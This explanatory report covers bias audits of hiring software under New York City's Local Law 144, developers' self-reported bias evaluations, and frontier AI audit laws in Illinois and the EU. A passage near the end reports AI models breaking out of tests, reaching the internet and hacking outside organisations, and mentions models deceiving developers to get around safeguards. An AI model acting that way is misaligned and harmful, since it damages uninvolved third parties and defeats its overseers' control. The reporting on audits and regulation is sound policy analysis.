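When software scores candidates without selecting any, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An earlier version of the rule compared average scores. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that neither method reliably detects bias, because groups can differ elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. Both groups have an impact ratio of 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will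 interview no women. Filippi and colleagues found that the metric could fail in a similar way on real recruitment data.

### No pass mark

The law does not set a minimum impact ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, software scores candidates for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

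Many people judge audit results by the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines on hiring. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, but one account describes it as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Federal officials, who faced up to 80,000 investigations a year by one estimate, used the rule to decide which cases deserved attention.

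American courts do not treat the impact ratio as the legal test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains how courts handle these claims. The person suing must first show a disparity, usually with statistics. The impact ratio bears only on this step, and even here courts generally prefer tests of statistical significance. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that argument succeeds, the employer can lose if a less discriminatory practice would have met its needs.

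Raghavan and Kim's examples show that the four-fifths rule ignores sample size and depends on how selective the employer is. A firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67 for women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio for men would have been 0.67. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio with much stronger evidence of a disparity, though the gap is still not quite significant at the 0.05 level. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the test with a gap of half a percentage point, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes with a gap of 17 points.

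The ratio also doesn't show whether the software works, since software that chose people at random would pass. Raghavan and Kim want audits to report how accurate the predictions are, whether accuracy differs between groups, and whether the same score means the same thing for each group. They would still compare selection rates, because accuracy tests rely on records such as past performance reviews, which may be biased, like the arrest records used to test COMPAS.

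Watkins and Chen blame computer scientists for some of the confusion. Popular fairness toolkits label the ratio "disparate impact", which suggests that one calculation can answer a question that courts decide in several steps.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discusses Local Law 144 alongside amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. The amendments, in force since January 2026, require notices about AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions. Illinois therefore bans an outcome that Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and publish, so an employer that hires in both places has to do more than publish its ratios.

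### What employers posted

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

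| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Most of these employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not be typical of, say, shops or warehouses.

The missing audits do not prove that anyone broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply to it, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City.

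Only 9 of the 386 ratios that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and those clients had a reason, since a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. A federal case can cost much more than the fine for ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). The auditors gave impressions rather than a count, but their accounts suggest that employers are more likely to publish good results.

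A later study found more low ratios. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

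No group can have a higher selection rate than the most selected group, so an impact ratio should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the most selected.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

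lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown).

DCWP's first example has 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were Black men, the selection rate for Black men would be between 20% (95/476) and 72% (345/476), depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Dividing by the 52.2% selection rate for white men gives an impact ratio between 0.38 and 1.39, compared with the reported 0.81. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the published ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure would be 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

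Some audits used data that had little to do with the employer. The rules let employers share an audit that pools their data, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The rules also allow test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure the software's effect on people.

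Gerchick and one co-author work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. But they published their data and code, so employers and auditors can check the findings.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

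A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain about hiring software reached the right place.

The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obeyed the law. In a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office explains that DCWP had particular trouble detecting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints is least effective against the employers that disclose the least.

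DCWP has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stronger enforcement and advises employers to prepare, but it sells these audits and would gain from extra demand. There do not seem to be any published figures on investigations or fines since the review. DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), showed no amendment as of July 2026, so employers still decide for themselves whether the narrow definition covers them.

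### Objections from employers and vendors

Some employers objected to the cost and delay. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told DCWP in January 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and could not process them without data analysis. It feared that waiting ten business days before using its software would prolong staff shortages. The final rule lets employers give notice on their websites, so an employer that keeps a notice there permanently should not have to wait separately for each applicant.

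Another commenter defended the software by comparing it with the usual alternative, a person who glances at a CV for ten seconds and leaves no record of why they rejected it. The comparison is a fair criticism of the law, because employers do not have to report selection rates for human reviewers. Wright and colleagues agree that applicants need this information, since someone who avoids the software because of a low ratio may be assessed by a more biased person.

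Employers who say the law does not apply to them may also be right, since DCWP chose the narrow definition. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped to shape that definition. The same lobbying influenced the decision not to require audits to cover characteristics such as age and disability.

Most employers lease their software, and the vendor usually controls the model and its training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a developer based elsewhere, so the employer has to answer for a system that neither it nor its auditor may be able to inspect. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

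One commenter on the draft rules warned that auditors might favour large clients unless the city regulated them too. The final rule bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

### What the fixed metric achieved

By specifying the metric, the city prevented employers from trying several fairness measures and reporting the most flattering one. It also let outsiders check the auditors' work. Gerchick and colleagues could identify ratios above 1 as a problem because the rules give a formula for the ratio, and they could combine results from 11 auditors because all 11 had calculated roughly the same thing.

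But an employer can still influence the result by choosing which data to use, or avoid reporting it by giving the software slightly less weight in hiring decisions. The fixed metric also doesn't show whether a gap is justified, because it doesn't measure how well the selected and rejected candidates would have done the job. As with COMPAS, a different metric might have led to a different conclusion.

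Wright and colleagues suggest covering all software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it, and publishing every audit in one place. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use the software. Either change would make it much easier to tell whether an employer without an audit was required to have one.

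A minimum ratio is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues think setting one could improve the law, even if the number were arbitrary. They also note that employers might publish more if a good-faith audit gave them some legal protection. Raghavan and Kim warn that employers would choose whatever data helped them pass if passing an audit gave them immunity. A register seems the better first step, because a minimum ratio doesn't help when nobody outside the company sees the audit.

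## AI companies' reports on their own models and the new audit laws

A single general-purpose AI model can end up in hiring software, a bank's loan system and a homework app. Local Law 144 puts duties on the employer that uses the hiring software, not on the model's developer. The developer usually publishes a report, often called a model card or system card, when it releases the model, with the results of tests it chose and ran itself. Such testing is called first-party evaluation, while third-party evaluation is done by someone independent of the developer.

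### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared the two. They collected 186 reports that developers had published at release and 248 later sources, most of them papers and public rankings by outsiders. They looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Each source received a score for how much detail it gave on an impact:

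- 0: nothing.
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X".
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little about the method.
- 3: enough about the method and its limits for a reader to understand the result.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The release reports alone averaged about 0.56, calculated from their published quarterly scores, so the 0.77 probably includes results that developers published later, which tended to be more detailed.

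Scores varied widely by developer. On bias, Google's 15 release reports averaged 2.0, OpenAI's 17 averaged 1.47, Anthropic's nine averaged 1.22 and Mistral's 11 averaged 0.27. xAI's three reports scored zero on all seven impacts.

Several members of the research team disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The team applied the same procedure to everyone, and the scores show no clear sign of favouritism. Hugging Face, which employs some of the team, averaged only 0.43. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and gave identical scores on 85% of them.

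### How far the comparison holds

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each impact, so nearly every paper had something to report. A developer that published nothing about bias got a zero for it, while an outside researcher who never looked at that model did not appear in the data. The team also kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers normally insist on a description of the method.

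On bias, 125 of the 186 release reports scored zero, which pulls the average down to about 0.70. The other 61 averaged about 2.1. Third parties averaged at least 2.8, judging from the published totals. So about two-thirds of the gap between developers and third parties comes from developers that reported nothing, and about a third from developers whose reports were less detailed than those of third parties.

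Reuel and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for the year, the developer and the type of organisation, the odds of a higher score on bias were still about 38 times as high for third parties. But the adjustment doesn't correct for the fact that only developers can get a zero for saying nothing, because it uses the same data. Reuel and colleagues also write that the gap persists across all seven impacts, although they found no third-party reports on moderation work and so could not make the comparison there.

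"Third party" is a loose label here too. Twenty of the later sources came from developers that tested their own models alongside other companies' models. Reuel and colleagues counted the results for the other companies' models as third-party evaluations, although the developers had a stake in how their competitors' models performed.

The scale also measures how much detail developers give, not the quality of their tests. A developer could score 3 for a misleading result if it pooled all minority groups, as in the experiments on fairness hacking, and explained exactly how it did so. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that nobody can judge whether a test was sound until its developer has described it.

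None of this excuses developers for leaving out bias evaluations. Two-thirds of their release reports contained none, and that figure does not depend on any comparison with outside evaluations. The study is weaker evidence that outside researchers test for bias adequately, because they prefer to test famous models. Its search found 29 third-party results on bias for Anthropic's models and 27 for Google's, but none for Baidu's or for those of the non-profit Ai2.

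### Why reports said less about bias

The table gives average scores for release reports, weighted by the number of reports in each quarter.

| Year of release | Reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

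The score for reporting on bias fell from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second half. It was still 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Only 11 reports date from that last quarter, and four thorough ones would be enough to produce such an average, so it is too early to call the rise a recovery. The data do not cover models released since then.

Some companies reported less about bias tests over time. Meta reported them in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The average could also fall because different companies are releasing models. American developers averaged 1.09 on bias and Chinese developers 0.25, so a larger share of Chinese releases would lower the average even if no company changed its reporting.

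They interviewed ten people about the reasons: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. One company employee, who works on model design, said that bias got reasonable attention but was "not a priority right now", adding, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." The employee also said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another employee said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad.

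Reporting on sensitive content declined less. The interviews suggest that this is because an abusive chatbot immediately embarrasses its maker, so companies already treat abusive output as a business risk. An academic interviewee thought that bias and unequal performance mattered less to a company's reputation.

These accounts come from a few people, most of whom the researchers knew, and they cannot show how common the practice is. But they are rare insider descriptions of a conflict of interest. The first employee did not claim that the company had stopped testing for bias. If it tests but withholds the results, the public is in much the same position as patients when a drug company does not publish a trial.

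A more innocent explanation is that fairness is hard to define for a model with no fixed purpose. The loan model at the start of this report approves or refuses people, so anyone with the data can count approvals. A general-purpose model writes poems, summarises CVs and fixes code, and most of these tasks involve no favourable decision to count. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness once another company has put the model to use. A developer could therefore honestly doubt whether a bias score means much.

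That doubt probably explains part of the lack of reporting, but it explains the decline poorly. Meta published such tests when its models were new and the methods were less developed. Reporting on energy use, which doesn't depend on definitions of fairness, fell even further.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes by asking it thousands of questions, but they can't find out this way how much the developer paid the people who labelled its data. Reuel and colleagues found information about these workers in only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%), and none from third parties. Developers are also the only authoritative source on where the training data came from and on most of the costs.

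Outsiders can estimate a model's energy use if they know what hardware it ran on and for how long. To estimate its emissions, they also need to know where the electricity came from, and one interviewee complained that some computing companies would not reveal even the postcode of a data centre.

OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, so people choosing a model in the meantime had to decide without them. An outside evaluator usually cannot start until a model is released, but the developer could have had results ready that day.

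A law could therefore help outsiders by making developers disclose facts that only they have, or by giving somebody else the right to inspect. Recent laws do some of both, though mostly for risks other than unfairness.

### Illinois and the auditor's contract

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start a year later.

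The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with this and related duties.

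The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Act forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, and the report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

The Act does not define a financial interest, so a large consulting contract may or may not count. It also does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor after a critical report, or require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. The state could have paid the auditors from a common fund. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the Act, so adding a levy for audits would not have been a large change.

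The law's strongest feature is the access it gives auditors, who can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable, since a leak could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who cannot take notes will find it harder to justify a finding later.

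Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, but it does not require the developer to give them one.

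### What an Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers the developer's conduct, not the model itself. If a company's framework sets a threshold for how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards for models that exceed it, the auditor would check that the company had assessed the model against the threshold and added any safeguards required. The company largely decides where to set the threshold, although its framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and the industry's best practices.

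The audit does not cover fairness. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that led banks to refuse loans to thousands of creditworthy people would fall outside this definition, however much the applicants lost. Illinois laws against discrimination still apply, but they do not give anyone the access that the auditor has.

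The narrow scope is defensible because an auditor can check a short list of severe risks more thoroughly than every harm a model might do, and mass deaths are a sensible place to start. But a developer could receive a clean audit without having said anything about bias, and customers may not realise that the audit didn't cover it.

A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its framework or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives no one else a right to sue over a violation. It also leaves the regulation of frontier models to the state alone, so an Illinois city could not write its own stricter rules the way Cambridge did for recombinant DNA.

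California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act resemble the Illinois law in most other ways. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as an emerging national standard for transparency, under which large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to state officials. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. All three laws require developers to disclose more than before, but mostly about dangers that have little to do with fairness.

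### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union's approach is more direct because a public body can do some of the measuring. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 100 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

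The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It will have to choose carefully which models to examine.

Fairness gets only slightly more attention in Europe than in the American state laws. Raman and colleagues note that the AI Act contains provisions against discrimination, but its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety. The accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models focuses on serious incidents and malfunctions. A bias that harms each person slightly but affects millions is easy to miss under such rules.

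The limits of the Commission's powers are also disputed. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But a separate article requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. Lawyers could interpret these provisions together in more than one way, and the question became urgent in the summer of 2026.

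In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it believed were part of the exercise.

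OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests under the Act dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

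The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, which cited unnamed sources. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was "currently assessing the replies". No investigation had formally begun by 6 December.

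Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covers this, because both incidents happened during tests. Whether it does may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale, since the exemption covers only the period before release. It is also unclear whether a test that accidentally reaches real companies counts as testing in real-world conditions, which seems to mean deliberate testing.

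There is good reason to exempt such tests, because developers run them to find out what a model might do, and a company that risked a fine for every alarming result might run fewer of them or make them less realistic. Universities would also struggle to treat each experiment like a product launch.

That reason is much weaker once a test harms people outside the company. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research, just as the members of r/changemyview had not agreed to take part in the University of Zurich's. The law could sensibly exempt tests that stay inside the developer's own systems and hold the developer responsible for tests that do not. A court may eventually have to decide whether the Act already makes that distinction.

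Part of this argument does not arise in Illinois, where frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But the summer's hacks would probably not have counted as "critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 72 hours, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards.

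### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Some AI companies say they want stricter outside checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out possible legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

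This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, because an evaluator inside the laboratory could test a model before the company released it, while an Illinois auditor reads the company's records once a year. As in Gujarat, the evaluators' independence would depend on who appointed them and whether the company could have them replaced.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Established companies can gain from expensive rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in what the rules require.

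That interest is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it does not show that the plan is bad. Outsiders can check whether a rule mainly burdens newcomers. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with revenues above $500 million, so it is poorly suited to keeping small competitors out. A government's power to block training could harm competition more, depending on who exercised it.

Capture could also happen less visibly, through the standard. Illinois asks developers to explain how they consider "industry-consensus best practices", a consensus that the leading companies can do a lot to shape. For this reason, one academic whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted governments to work with technical experts who did not necessarily come from companies.

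### Access for independent researchers

All these proposals concern evaluators appointed by law or hired by a company. Most third-party evaluation of bias comes from researchers in neither group. They generally use the same public version of a model as any other customer, under the developer's terms of service.

Tests for harmful behaviour can look like misuse, and a developer can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked the major developers to promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. The value of such a promise depends on whether a developer can withdraw it when the results are unflattering, and protection written into law would be harder to withdraw.

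Developers reasonably worry that a person who wants help with a cyberattack could claim to be a researcher to get such protection. If the developer decides who qualifies, it can turn away its critics, so a university body or a public agency seems a better choice.

Reuel and colleagues also want a safe harbour for developers that report problems in good faith, since fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages them from publishing. This could lead developers to publish some results they now withhold, but it would have to be narrow, because a company should not escape responsibility for a discriminatory product by reporting the discrimination. Reuel and colleagues recommend access rights and steady funding for independent evaluators, and suggest a public system through which developers could report energy use securely. They warn that new reporting duties could burden small developers most,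 and that companies might comply superficially.

Raman and colleagues propose dividing the work on fairness between the company that provides a model and the company that uses it. The provider should study how its design choices affect fairness and disclose whom it supplies, or at least reveal enough for outsiders to do that research. It would not have to guarantee fair outcomes in settings it cannot foresee. The company using the model should test it on the people it serves.

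Under this division, a bank that built its loan system on a general-purpose model would compare approvals and errors across its applicants. If several banks found the same gap, an outside researcher who knew they all used the same model could ask whether the model was the cause. Without the provider's disclosure, each bank's result would look like a separate problem.
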